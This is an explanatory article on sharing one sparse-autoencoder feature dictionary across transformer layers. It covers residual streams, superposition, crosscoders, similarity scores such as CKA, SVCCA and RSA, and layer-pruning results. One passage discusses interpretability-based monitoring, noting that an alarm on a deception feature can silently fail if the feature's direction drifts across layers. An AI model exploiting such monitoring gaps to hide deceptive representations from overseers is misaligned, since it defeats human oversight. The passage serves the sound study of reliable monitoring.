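# One feature dictionary for many layers, judged by representational similarity

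## What would it mean for many layers to share one feature dictionary?

A feature dictionary is a list of properties that a neural network represents internally, such as "this text is in French" or "someone mentioned a dog", each paired with the pattern of activity that encodes it. Interpretability researchers, who study how networks work internally, build these dictionaries because a network's raw numbers mean very little to a human reader. A language model can have dozens of layers, and researchers usually build a separate dictionary for each. They can instead build one dictionary for many layers, or even for several models.

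Whether a shared dictionary makes sense depends on how similar the layers are. Researchers can measure this with summary scores such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) and representational similarity analysis (RSA), or they can train a shared dictionary and measure how much performance it loses. Both kinds of evidence are hard to interpret until researchers define a feature and decide what would make a feature at layer 5 the same as one at layer 20.

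### The residual stream

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, which then passes through the layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Neither block replaces the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back, so that

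x(ℓ+1) = x(ℓ) + u(ℓ+1),

where x(ℓ) is the vector after layer ℓ and u(ℓ+1) is whatever the next layer adds. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described this running sum, the residual stream, as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and all layers communicate through it. The vector at one token position and one layer is an activation vector. It has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

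Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so information stays there until a later layer cancels it. If layer 3 adds five units along some direction and no later layer writes along that direction, the five units are still there at layer 30. This is the main reason to expect, before any measurement, that one dictionary can serve many layers. The expectation could still fail, because a later layer can subtract the five units and write them back along a different direction. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some attention heads and MLP neurons do erase what other components wrote.

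The individual entries of the vector have no special status either. Rotating the whole stream, and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. So researchers look for meaningful directions in the space of activation vectors and don't expect single entries to mean anything.

### Features and superposition

The working assumption behind most of this research, the linear representation hypothesis, is that an activation vector is roughly a weighted sum of feature directions:

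x ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

Here wᵢ is the direction of feature i, and fᵢ is how strongly that feature is present on the current input. If a model had no more features than dimensions, all the directions could be at right angles, and an observer could read each feature without interference from the others. But researchers think that language models represent far more features than they have dimensions, so some directions must overlap, which is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) explains that a purely linear network can do no better than store the principal components of its data (the directions of greatest variation), but that adding a slight nonlinearity can let it store more features than it has dimensions.

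An example from Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, shows how this can work by storing two on-or-off features in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. A value of 1 means the first feature is present, −1 means the second is, and 0 means neither is. The scheme fails only when both are present, because they cancel to 0. If each feature independently appears on one input in a hundred, that happens once in ten thousand inputs. Overlap therefore does little harm as long as features are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time. It does cause interference, in which a reading along one feature's direction also picks up some of every overlapping feature that is active.

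Superposition also explains why standard tools such as principal component analysis are not enough. They return at most as many directions as the space has dimensions. To find all the features, a method has to allow many more directions than that and require that only a few be active at once.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that does this. It takes an activation vector x and rewrites it as a sum of a few learned directions chosen from a large set. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use a version called TopK, which consists of an encoder and a decoder:

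z = TopK(E(x − b))

x̂ = Dz + b

The encoder subtracts a learned offset b from the activation vector x and multiplies the result by a matrix E, giving one score per dictionary entry. TopK keeps the k largest scores, perhaps 32, and sets the rest to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining score by the matching column of D, sums the results and adds b back. Training adjusts E, D and b until the reconstruction x̂ is close to x, in squared distance, over a very large number of activation vectors. Nobody specifies beforehand what the entries should stand for. After training, a person or another language model usually labels an entry by looking at the inputs that give it the highest scores.

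Each entry is called a latent. It has an activation zᵢ on every input and a decoder direction, the i-th column of D, which is what it contributes to the reconstruction. A latent "fires" when zᵢ is above zero. The word "feature" is better kept for what the network itself represents, since a given latent may or may not match one of those features. Good reconstruction is not enough to show that it does. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with k = 1 could reconstruct perfectly by having a latent for practically every point in the space, but would be uninformative.

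Two measurements of quality come up constantly. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the squared reconstruction error divided by the variance of the activations:

FVU = ‖x − x̂‖² / Var(x)

Averaged over many inputs, the fraction of variance unexplained is 0 for perfect reconstruction and 1 for a dictionary no better than always guessing the mean activation. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik and colleagues, 2024) uses it instead of plain squared error because activation vectors have different magnitudes at different layers. Training with plain squared error would fit a shared dictionary mostly to the layers with the largest vectors.

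FVU still weights a direction in proportion to how much it varies, but a direction that varies very little can matter a lot to the output. Researchers therefore use a splice test. They run the model, replace one layer's activations with their reconstruction, let the remaining layers run as normal, and measure how much worse the predictions get, usually as a rise in cross-entropy loss (the standard penalty for giving the true next token a low probability).

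The choice of scale greatly affects how good a result looks. Some people compare the damage with that from setting the layer's activations to zero, which is so destructive that almost any dictionary looks good by comparison. An SAE with 16 million latents, which Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4, scored 98.2% on that scale. Yet GPT-4 with the same SAE spliced in predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. For shared dictionaries, the more useful comparison is with a dedicated SAE, one trained on a single layer of a single model, because the gap between the two is the loss due to sharing.

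### Three meanings of "the same feature"

Suppose an SAE at layer 5 and an SAE at layer 20 each have a latent for dogs. Calling these two latents the same feature could mean at least three things.

Two layers could share a feature in the sense that their decoder directions for it point the same way in the residual stream. Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) relied on this meaning in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, when they proposed a single dictionary for all the layers of a transformer. They argued that if each layer's output is the sum of everything written so far, the same building blocks should appear at every depth. The multi-layer SAE of Lawson and colleagues makes the same assumption. In this type of dictionary, called a tied dictionary, each latent has one direction for all layers, but the encoder treats the vectors from layer 5 and layer 20 as separate examples,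 so the latent can be active at one and inactive at the other.

Or they could have the same firing pattern, being active on the same inputs whatever their directions. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) built this meaning into the crosscoder, a shared dictionary they introduced in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. A crosscoder latent has a single activation for each input, computed from all the layers together, and a separate decoder direction for each layer. Lindsey and colleagues themselves contrast this with the work of Yun and colleagues.

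The last possibility is that a shared feature has the same effect on the output at each layer, so suppressing the dog feature at layer 5 would change what the model writes in the same way as suppressing it at layer 20. Training a tied dictionary or a crosscoder doesn't test for this, since both learn only to reconstruct activations. An example from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) shows that two latents can fire together but have different effects, even in similar layers of one model. When asked the color of grass, the model activates both latents on the same token, and both look like latents for "green" from their top examples. Suppressing one changes the answer to "Red". Suppressing the other changes the answer only when the question is about the hex value of green, because that latent feeds into later latents about hexadecimal color codes.

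It is probably rare for a feature to have exactly the same effect at distant layers. A change at layer 5 can act through the layers between 5 and 20, which a change at layer 20 can't, so the two effects match only if those layers don't use the feature.

These meanings imply different ways for a feature to change with depth. In direction drift, a feature fires on the same inputs at two layers but points in a different direction. In content drift, the feature fires on different inputs or stands for something different. One direction that Yun and colleagues found illustrates content drift. At the bottom of the network, it responds most strongly to the word "left" in several senses, and a few layers up only to "left" as the past tense of "leave". Although the direction is the same at both layers, a label based on the lower layer would be wrong for the upper one.

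Each kind of shared dictionary handles one of these drifts but struggles with the other. A tied dictionary cannot show that a feature has moved. If the dog feature turns to a new direction halfway up, the dictionary needs one latent for the lower layers and another for the upper layers, so it looks as though one feature stopped and an unrelated one started. A crosscoder can represent the change in direction, but each latent has only one activation per input, shared across all layers. If the dog feature is active on "hot dog" at layer 5 but not at layer 20, the crosscoder must either split the feature in two, with a separate latent for hot dogs that writes only to the early layers, or keep one latent that is wrong at one of the layers.

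### Why researchers want one dictionary

The plainest reason to share a dictionary is to reduce the number of latents. Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, contains more than 400 SAEs and took over a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3, according to Shi and colleagues. If a feature persists through thirty layers, thirty single-layer SAEs may each learn it, and somebody has to label it thirty times. A shared dictionary could in principle learn it once. Sharing would leave fewer latents to train, store and label, but would reduce computing time much less. Lawson and colleagues note that one multi-layer SAE takes about as much compute to train as a full set of single-layer SAEs on the same number of tokens, because it has to process every layer's activations.

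Duplicates also clutter circuits, the diagrams in which researchers trace how some features give rise to others. Lindsey and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which two features combine to form a third and all three then persist. Dedicated SAEs would show 13 latents, one for each feature at each layer where it is present, and most of the arrows would connect a feature to its own duplicate one layer later. An ideal crosscoder would show only three latents. The cross-layer transcoder, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used in *Circuit Tracing*, is also meant to avoid these duplicates. Each of its latents reads the residual stream at one layer and helps reconstruct the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones.

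A simpler diagram may oversimplify the model's computation, though. Ameisen and colleagues concede that even a perfect reconstruction would not guarantee that their replacement works by the same mechanism as the model. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows, in a toy model whose true workings are known, that the transcoder can turn a computation of several steps into a sum of one-step shortcuts that produces the same behavior.

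Another, less obvious reason to share a dictionary is that neighboring layers may each compute part of a single feature, which Lindsey and colleagues call cross-layer superposition. An SAE trained on one layer would capture only part of such a feature, but a dictionary that covers the layers jointly might recover all of it.

A shared dictionary would let people who monitor or audit models reuse a label or an alarm across layers. Lawson and colleagues point out that matching latents from separately trained SAEs is not straightforward, so a label or an alarm set up at one layer normally has to be rebuilt at the next. Extending the same idea to two versions of a model gives model diffing, in which an auditor studies what changed since the last version that passed review, much as programmers review edits rather than the whole program.

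All of this depends on the latent being the same thing in every layer that shares it. If a feature for deception changes direction in the later layers, an alarm on the old direction can fail to go off while the model still represents deception. If the feature's content changes instead, the alarm still goes off, but in response to something other than what its label describes, and the overseer who reads it has no reason to suspect that.

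## What do CKA, SVCCA and RSA measure, and what do they ignore?

Training a shared dictionary takes a lot of compute, so it would help to know beforehand whether two layers are similar enough to share one. Similarity scores seem to offer a way to check this with little compute. To calculate a score, a researcher runs the same n inputs through a network, records the activation vectors at both layers, and reduces the two recordings to one number. In a language model, each input is usually a token in its context. The recordings form two tables, X for layer A and Y for layer B, with one row per token and one column per entry of the activation vector.

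Every score ignores some differences between X and Y. If layer B is an exact copy of layer A rotated by 90 degrees, some scores are 1 and another is 0. Which result is useful depends on what the researcher wants to do with the layers.

### Representational similarity analysis

RSA comes from neuroscience. In *Representational similarity analysis*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) wanted to test computer models against brain recordings, but could not tell which unit of a model corresponded to which cell or which point in a brain scan. So they compared only how the inputs relate to one another within the model and within the brain.

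For each pair of inputs, RSA computes how dissimilar the two activation vectors are. Kriegeskorte and colleagues used 1 minus the Pearson correlation, which is 0 for two vectors with the same pattern and 2 for two with opposite patterns. For n inputs, the results form an n-by-n table called the representational dissimilarity matrix. The table is symmetric with zeros on the diagonal, so it holds n(n−1)/2 separate numbers. The researcher builds the same table for the other layer and takes the Spearman correlation between the two sets of numbers, which depends only on rank order. A score of 1 means that both layers rank the pairs in the same order, from most to least similar. RSA applies to models as well as brains, and *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) lists comparisons between processing stages of a single model among its uses.

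What RSA ignores depends on the choice of dissimilarity, as Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) note in their survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models*. With Euclidean distance, rotating a layer's activations leaves every distance the same, so the score ignores rotation. With the original correlation distance, rotation can change the score, because Pearson correlation first subtracts the average of each vector's own entries, and rotation changes that average. Rotating a layer may therefore change the RSA score in one paper but not in another.

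### SVCCA

*SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) represents each neuron by its column in the layer's table, which lists the neuron's responses to all n inputs. It represents the layer by the space of all linear combinations of these columns. Two layers are alike if their spaces are nearly the same.

SVCCA has two steps. The first is a singular value decomposition, which finds each layer's principal components and keeps enough of them to explain 99% of the variance. The second is canonical correlation analysis (CCA). CCA looks for one weighted mix of layer A's components and one of layer B's that correlate as strongly as possible over the inputs, and records the correlation ρ₁. It then looks for the next best pair, uncorrelated with the pairs already found, and continues until the smaller layer has no directions left. The score is the average:

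SVCCA = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₘ) / m,

where m is the number of components kept from the smaller layer.

CCA alone counts a correlation of 0.9 the same whether the direction is important or trivial. Raghu and colleagues argued that many low-variance directions are mostly noise, so they removed them before applying CCA. As evidence that this loses little, they found that keeping only the top 25 SVCCA directions in a 512-neuron layer of a network trained to classify small images gave nearly the same accuracy as keeping everything. It is less clear that the cut is harmless for a feature dictionary, since a rare feature contributes very little variance but may be the one that a safety team cares about.

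CCA gives the same score after any invertible linear map, which is any mix of rotating, stretching and shearing that another linear map can undo. Raghu and colleagues wanted this property so they could compare layers and networks whose neurons have no natural alignment. A network's next layer could undo such a map with its own weights, so the map need not change what the network does. SVCCA has this property only if the map doesn't change which components survive the 99% cut.

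### Centered kernel alignment

In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) argued that a similarity score that ignores every invertible linear map ignores too much. They proved that when the activation vectors have at least as many entries as there are inputs, such a score can't distinguish any two full-rank layers, because some linear map takes one layer's activations to the other's. They also argued that scale carries information. Networks trained from different random starting weights end up with similar large principal components, and gradient descent learns first along high-variance directions, so stretching a layer's activations along some directions changes how the network learns.

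Their alternative, CKA, resembles RSA with dot products in place of distances. The researcher centers X and Y by subtracting each column's mean, then computes XXᵀ, the n-by-n table of dot products between tokens at layer A, and YYᵀ, the same table for layer B. CKA is the cosine of the angle between these tables, with each table treated as one long vector. Some algebra gives a form that doesn't need the n-by-n tables:

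CKA = ‖XᵀY‖²_F / (‖XᵀX‖_F ‖YᵀY‖_F)

The Frobenius norm, ‖·‖_F, is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Apart from a constant, the numerator is the sum of the squared covariances between each entry of the vector at layer A and each entry of the vector at layer B. The denominator rescales the result, called linear CKA, to lie between 0 and 1. The word "kernel" refers to the option of replacing the dot product with another similarity function, such as the RBF kernel, which can give more weight to small distances. Kornblith and colleagues found that linear and RBF CKA mostly agreed.

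CKA ignores rotation and uniform scaling, but it can change when some directions are stretched more than others. It gives large principal components much more weight than small ones. Kornblith and colleagues showed that CKA and the mean squared CCA correlation both sum the squared overlaps between the two layers' principal components. CCA weights the overlaps equally, while CKA multiplies each by the variances of the two components.

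The effect can be large. Suppose that each layer has one component with variance 100 and a hundred components with variance 1, and that the layers have only the big component in common. Then

CKA = 100² / (100² + 100 × 1²) ≈ 0.99,

although half of each layer's variance is unrelated to the other layer. SVCCA would keep 99 components from each layer, find one perfect match among them and give about 0.01. Kornblith and colleagues saw something similar in practice. In the next-to-last layer of two image classifiers, which had 64 units, the part that the networks had in common had about 10 dimensions, one for each class of image.

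### Neighbors and angles

CKA and RSA use every pair of tokens, including pairs that are far apart, while mutual nearest-neighbor overlap uses only close pairs. The version in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) lists each token's k nearest neighbors at layer A and at layer B, counts the tokens that appear on both lists, divides by k and averages over all tokens. If a token's ten nearest neighbors at layer 5 include six of its ten nearest at layer 20, that token contributes 0.6. The score doesn't change under rotation, uniform scaling or any other transformation that preserves the neighbor lists.

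Two layers of one transformer also allow a much simpler comparison, because their vectors have the same entries. The researcher can take one token's vector a at layer A and its vector b at layer B and compute the cosine of the angle between them:

cos θ = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Averaging over tokens gives a score for the pair of layers. Some researchers instead report the angle, often divided by 180 degrees so that it runs from 0 to 1, and call it angular distance. Angular distance ignores the vectors' lengths but not rotation, since a rotated vector makes an angle with the original.

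| Score | Rotating one layer | Scaling one layer uniformly | Any invertible linear map of one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA, Euclidean distance | ignored | ignored | changes the score |
| RSA, correlation distance | changes the score | ignored | changes the score |
| CCA | ignored | ignored | ignored |
| SVCCA | ignored | ignored | ignored only if the 99% cut keeps the same subspace |
| Linear CKA | ignored | ignored | changes the score |
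| Mutual nearest neighbors | ignored | ignored | changes the score |
| Same-token cosine | changes the score | ignored | changes the score |

None of these raw scores has a trustworthy zero, either, because even unrelated layers can score well above it, as Gröger and colleagues show.

### Can a score find the matching layer?

Kornblith and colleagues also tested the scores on a problem with a known answer. They trained ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network, a type used for images, from different random starting weights. For each layer of one copy, they looked for the most similar layer in another copy and counted a success if it was at the same depth. Linear CKA succeeded 99.3% of the time. Linear regression, which measures how well a linear map predicts one layer from the other, succeeded 45.4% of the time. SVCCA succeeded 9.9% of the time when they averaged the correlations and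 15.1% when they averaged the squared correlations. For plain CCA, these figures were 1.4% and 10.6%. Guessing among the nine layers they compared would succeed about 11% of the time.

CKA has become a dominant tool for comparing networks since this 2019 result, but its advantage didn't carry over to transformers. In the same paper, Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test on ten transformer encoders trained to translate English into German, each with 12 sublayers. On residual stream vectors, taken just after each sublayer adds its output back, the mean squared version of CCA succeeded 95.2% of the time, SVCCA 84.7% and linear CKA 73.6%. These are the vectors that a shared dictionary would have to reconstruct. One likely reason for the reversal is that this test used 75,804 tokens, far more than the number of entries in each vector, so the proof against CCA didn't apply.

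The test is also less demanding than sharing a dictionary. A score passes if it is higher for the right layer than for the others, so 0.4 against 0.3 is enough. The test therefore doesn't establish how high CKA must be for two layers to share a dictionary.

There is better evidence that CKA detects something real within a single network. Kornblith and colleagues made an image classifier eight times deeper by repeating its layers, which lowered its accuracy from 93.9% to 91.3%. By CKA, more than half of the layers were very similar to the last one. When they trained a simple classifier on each layer's activations, accuracy stopped improving less than halfway up the network. At least in this case, high CKA between layers went with layers that contributed nothing further to the task. Skip connections, the kind that make up a transformer's residual stream, can also produce high similarity. Both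 Raghu and colleagues and Kornblith and colleagues saw that they make distant layers look alike.

The scores are much less informative about what a network computes. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, trained thousands of small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, on three tasks. In one, the network had to remember the latest nonzero value, +1 or −1, on each of three inputs. The networks converged on much the same solution, with eight stable states, one for each combination of remembered values. Yet SVCCA grouped the networks by architecture and activation function, and CKA gave similar groupings. In some cases, a trained and an untrained network of the same type scored as more similar than two trained networks of different types. So none of these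 scores can establish that two features are the same, if that means having the same effect on the output.

### Four tokens and a rotation

A small example shows how the scores relate to shared dictionaries. Four tokens have the vectors (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) at layer A, and the same vectors rotated counterclockwise by an angle θ at layer B.

CKA, SVCCA and RSA are all exactly 1, whatever the angle. For CKA, XᵀX and YᵀY are both twice the identity matrix and XᵀY is twice a rotation matrix, so the formula gives 8 / (√8 × √8) = 1. SVCCA keeps both directions of each layer, since they have equal variance, and matches them perfectly. For RSA with Euclidean distance, opposite tokens are 2 apart and all other pairs are √2 apart, both before and after the turn. (Correlation distance breaks down here. At 45 degrees the first token becomes (0.71, 0.71), and a vector with equal entries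 has no defined correlation with anything.)

Suppose we fit a tied dictionary to layer A, with four latents and one active at a time. Each latent takes the direction of one token, and the reconstruction of layer A is perfect. After a 45-degree turn, the first token in layer B lies halfway between latent 1 and latent 3. The closest reconstruction with one latent is (0.71, 0), which misses (0, 0.71), or half of the vector's squared length. The same happens to the other three tokens, so the dictionary misses half of layer B's variance. For turns of up to 45 degrees, the missed share is sin²θ, which is 3% at 10 degrees and 25% at 30.

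At 90 degrees the error is zero again, but only because every token has moved onto another token's latent. The first token, for example, is now at (0, 1), which is latent 3. Anyone who labeled latent 3 from layer A would misread layer B, and couldn't detect the mistake from the reconstruction error. If two latents can be active, the same problem occurs at 45 degrees. The dictionary then reconstructs the first token perfectly as an equal mix of latents 1 and 3, although latent 3 stood for a different token.

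A crosscoder with four latents handles every angle. Its first latent has the direction (1, 0) at layer A and (cos θ, sin θ) at layer B, and fires on the first token at both. With one latent per token this is admittedly too easy, since a crosscoder of that size could fit any layer B at all. But the reason holds for dictionaries of any size. If a set of latents reconstructs layer A as

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

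and a linear map M takes layer A to layer B, then

Mx ≈ z₁(Md₁) + z₂(Md₂) + …

The activations z stay the same and only the directions change, as a crosscoder allows. A rotation also preserves the size of the reconstruction error, but a map that stretches some directions will stretch the errors along them too.

Two other changes to layer B give nearly the opposite result. In one, layer B triples the second coordinate of every token. In the other, layer B keeps both coordinates and adds a third, which is 1 for the first two tokens and −1 for the last two. This imitates a network that computes something new and writes it in an unused direction.

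| Layer B compared with layer A | Linear CKA | SVCCA | RSA (Euclidean) | Same-token cosine | Variance the tied dictionary misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turned by 45° | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 50% |
| Turned by 90° | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0%, but with the wrong latents |
| Second coordinate tripled | 0.78 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| New third coordinate | 0.58 | 1 | −1 | 0.71 | 50% |

Tripling a coordinate doesn't harm the tied dictionary, because the directions stay the same and only the activations grow. When a new coordinate is added, the dictionary at first loses half the variance. Adding two latents and allowing a second one to fire fixes this completely, and the original four still fire on the same tokens. Yet CKA and RSA are lower in these two harmless cases than in the rotations, where the latents' meanings change. RSA's values are so extreme because four tokens make only six pairs. Cosine does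 better on the tripled coordinate but can't distinguish a 45-degree rotation from the added coordinate.

A CKA or RSA score near 1 is therefore a good sign for a crosscoder. It means that a rotation and a change of scale nearly account for the difference between the layers, at least along the directions with the most variance, and a crosscoder can absorb both. A crosscoder can still work when the score is low, since it strictly requires only that the same latents fire with the same strengths at both layers. No linear map produces the new third coordinate from the first two, but the crosscoder still handles it. A tied dictionary requires the directions themselves to stay the same, and a score that ignores rotation can't test for that.

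Ignoring rotation made sense for the problems these methods were built for, because a brain and a model have no axes in common, and neither do two networks trained from different random weights. Klabunde and colleagues point out that ignoring rotation stops making sense once the axes mean something, as in word vectors where one axis runs from "dark" to "bright". Layers of a single transformer are closer to that situation because they share one residual stream, so if a feature points in a new direction at layer 20, the network has changed something.

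To assess a tied dictionary, a researcher can measure the rotation between layers directly. The orthogonal Procrustes method, which Klabunde and colleagues also describe, finds the rotation or reflection Q that brings one layer as close as possible to the other by minimizing ‖XQ − Y‖_F. Comparing this distance with the plain distance ‖X − Y‖_F shows how much of the difference Q removes. In the example, Q removes all of it for both turned layers and none of it for the tripled coordinate or the new one. Real activation vectors have thousands of entries, so Q can fit noise, and the comparison is only fair on tokens not used to choose Q.

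## How alike are the layers of a language model?

Most comparisons of a language model's layers come from researchers who want to make models smaller. If two layers hold nearly the same representation, the model may not need both, so they score every pair of layers for similarity and look for blocks of high scores. These maps also help predict where a shared dictionary might work, although sharing a dictionary and removing a layer require different kinds of similarity.

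### Blocks in the CKA maps

In the broadest of these studies, Usama and Jung (2026), in *Beyond Adjacent Layers*, compared all pairs of layers in thirteen models from six families, with 1.6 to 14 billion parameters. They ran 512 passages of web text, each 128 tokens long, through every model. At each layer they averaged the activation vectors over the passage, and then computed linear CKA between layers. The maps show three blocks: a few early layers, a large middle block whose layers are all very similar to each other, and a group of late layers. The early and late layers also resemble each other. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers numbered from 0, layers 0 to 2 belong to the same group as the last layers. (The paper starts the late part of this group at layer 19 in one place and at layer 25 in another.)

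Usama and Jung's main result is that pairs with a CKA of at least 0.8 are 3.6 to 15.9 times as often non-adjacent as adjacent. This sounds as if distant layers were more alike than neighbors, but there are simply many more distant pairs. A model with L layers has L − 1 adjacent pairs and (L − 1)(L − 2)/2 non-adjacent ones, so if every pair passed the threshold, the ratio would be (L − 2)/2. For the 36 layers of SmolLM3-3B that is 17, and the measured ratio is 15.9. It is more informative to look at the share of possible pairs that pass:

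| Model | Layers | Adjacent pairs with CKA ≥ 0.8 | Non-adjacent pairs with CKA ≥ 0.8 | Ratio of counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 25 of 25 | 300 of 300 (100%) | 12.0 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 36 | 35 of 35 | 555 of 595 (93%) | 15.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 31 of 31 | 376 of 465 (81%) | 12.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 30 of 31 | 182 of 465 (39%) | 6.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 26 of 27 | 125 of 351 (36%) | 4.8 |
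| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 32 of 35 | 114 of 595 (19%) | 3.6 |

In all thirteen models, at least 91% of adjacent layer pairs pass, while the share of non-adjacent pairs that pass varies from 19% to 100%. Adjacent layers are nearly always similar, but how far the similarity extends depends heavily on the model. In Gemma-2-2B, even the first and last layers score at least 0.8.

Averaging over a passage matters here because a dictionary works on single tokens. The same passages could be similar to each other in two layers even if the layers represent individual words differently. Averaging also leaves only 512 data points for vectors that have 3,584 entries in Qwen2.5-7B, which can inflate CKA.

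*A Sliding Layer Merging Method for Efficient Depth-Wise Pruning in LLMs* (Ding, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) shows a similar pattern in CKA maps of three Llama-family models, LLaMA2-7B, Vicuna-7B and LLaMA3-8B. The first two layers and the last layer are less similar to the rest, and the layers between them form patches of high similarity.

Further training seems to change such maps only locally. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (Lee, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared six base models with versions trained to reason. It computed CKA between activations inside the attention and MLP blocks, then reduced each map to one coordinate per layer, so that similar layers got similar coordinates. The overall profile was much the same before and after training, and the largest shifts fell in a stretch covering 15–35% of the layers. Copying the weights of that stretch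 into an instruction-tuned version of the same model raised average accuracy on three math tests by 3.2 to 5.1 percentage points, while copying equally long stretches from elsewhere lowered it. Comparing two nearly identical maps could therefore still miss an important change.

### Cosine similarity and growing vectors

Cosine similarity is a stricter test for a tied dictionary, because it drops when a layer rotates the vectors. Lawson and colleagues measured it between adjacent layers of the Pythia models, a series of language models of different sizes, over 10 million tokens. The average similarity rose with model size. Larger models tend to have more layers, so each layer may do a smaller share of the computation.

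Lawson and colleagues also found that residual stream vectors get longer with depth, which makes neighboring layers look more alike. If a layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to a stream vector of length 10, it turns the stream by about 6 degrees. If the stream vector has length 100, the same addition turns it by about 0.6 degrees. So a late layer can add a vector as long as an early layer does and still have a higher cosine similarity to its neighbor.

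Small changes in direction between neighboring layers can also add up. If each layer turns the residual stream in a new random direction, the cosines roughly multiply, so a similarity of 0.98 between neighbors becomes about 0.55 over thirty layers. High similarity between neighbors therefore doesn't establish that one set of directions suits the whole model.

Lawson and colleagues subtracted each layer's mean vector before computing cosines, citing the growth in vector length across layers. Cosine already ignores length, so the main benefit of the subtraction is that it removes whatever all tokens have in common. Suppose every vector is the sum of the same offset of length 10 and a token-dependent part of length 1 at right angles to it. Even if the token-dependent parts at two layers are completely unrelated, the cosine is 100/101, or 0.99. After subtracting the mean, it is 0. A dictionary's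 features only have to explain the token-dependent part, since its learned offset can absorb the mean.

Not everyone subtracts the mean. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression*, averaged the raw cosine over tokens for every pair of layers in five models. They report the result on a logarithmic scale, which converts back to an average cosine. Three of their models are also in Usama and Jung's study:

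| Model | Share of all layer pairs with CKA ≥ 0.8 | Average cosine over all layer pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82% | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-8B | 25% | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-14B | 25% | 0.64 |

The two scores rank the models in opposite orders. Llama's layers may keep the same relations between inputs but rotate the vectors, which would favor a crosscoder, while Qwen3's layers may keep more of the vectors' directions, which would favor a tied dictionary. The disagreement could also come from differences between the studies, since the CKA values come from averaged passages and a large shared offset could raise Qwen3's cosines. Computing both scores on the same centered token vectors would show which explanation is right.

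### Similar layers are not necessarily redundant

Because each layer only adds to the residual stream, researchers can remove one by setting its addition to zero. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that only the first layer was crucial, and that removing any other single layer barely worsened predictions. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) extends this to four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. Removing the first layer was catastrophic in all eight, but removing middle layers or slightly reordering them did little harm. Swapping two adjacent layers did less harm than removing one.

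Removing one middle layer does little damage, but the damage can accumulate when several are removed. In *No Free Swap* (2026), removing layer 5, 13 or 15 alone from the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium raised perplexity by 5.1%, 6.5% and 5.4% respectively. (Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy loss, so lower is better.) Removing all three raised it by 22.3%, more than the 17% sum of the separate increases.

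The middle layers do different jobs, even though later layers can still use the stream when some middle layers are missing. *Transformer Layers as Painters* (2024) tested whether one layer's weights could replace others' in Llama2-7B and BERT-Large by giving a run of middle layers the weights of the center layer. The models did much worse than when the same layers were skipped.

That combination is encouraging but not conclusive evidence for a shared dictionary, which needs the layers to represent things in the same way but not to do the same work. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) reports that removing about half the layers of Mamba, a non-transformer language model with a residual stream, reduced accuracy on one task only slightly. GPT-2 Small was similarly robust. The paper notes that all the layers could be using one set of directions, but that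 there could also be several distinct spaces, or layers could be able to work with more than one.

A small change to the stream can also be essential. In *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) removed the middle layers of three models one at a time and measured accuracy on ten datasets. Layer 16 of OLMo hardly changes its input, as measured by cosine similarity, yet removing it cut accuracy by 66% on average. The correlation between a layer's cosine similarity score and the change in accuracy when it was removed was moderate in Pythia (−0.46) and weak in Mistral (−0.23) and OLMo (−0.15). They also proved that a layer can change its input by an arbitrarily small angle and still be necessary for every correct answer, because later layers can amplify the change. In their construction, other layers make large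 changes that don't affect the answer.

This makes the splice test especially important for dictionaries, because a shared dictionary could miss everything that a layer like OLMo's layer 16 adds and still lose almost no variance.

### Which score is better for merging layers?

Usama and Jung used their similarity maps to halve the number of layers in each model. They clustered similar layers, kept one from each cluster, deleted the rest and briefly retrained the model. After retraining, Qwen2.5-7B had a perplexity of 35.01 with layers grouped by cosine similarity and 48.92 with layers grouped by CKA, compared with 6.67 for the full model. Before retraining, the perplexities were 288 and 1,481. Averaging the weights within each cosine group, instead of keeping one layer, gave 57.23.

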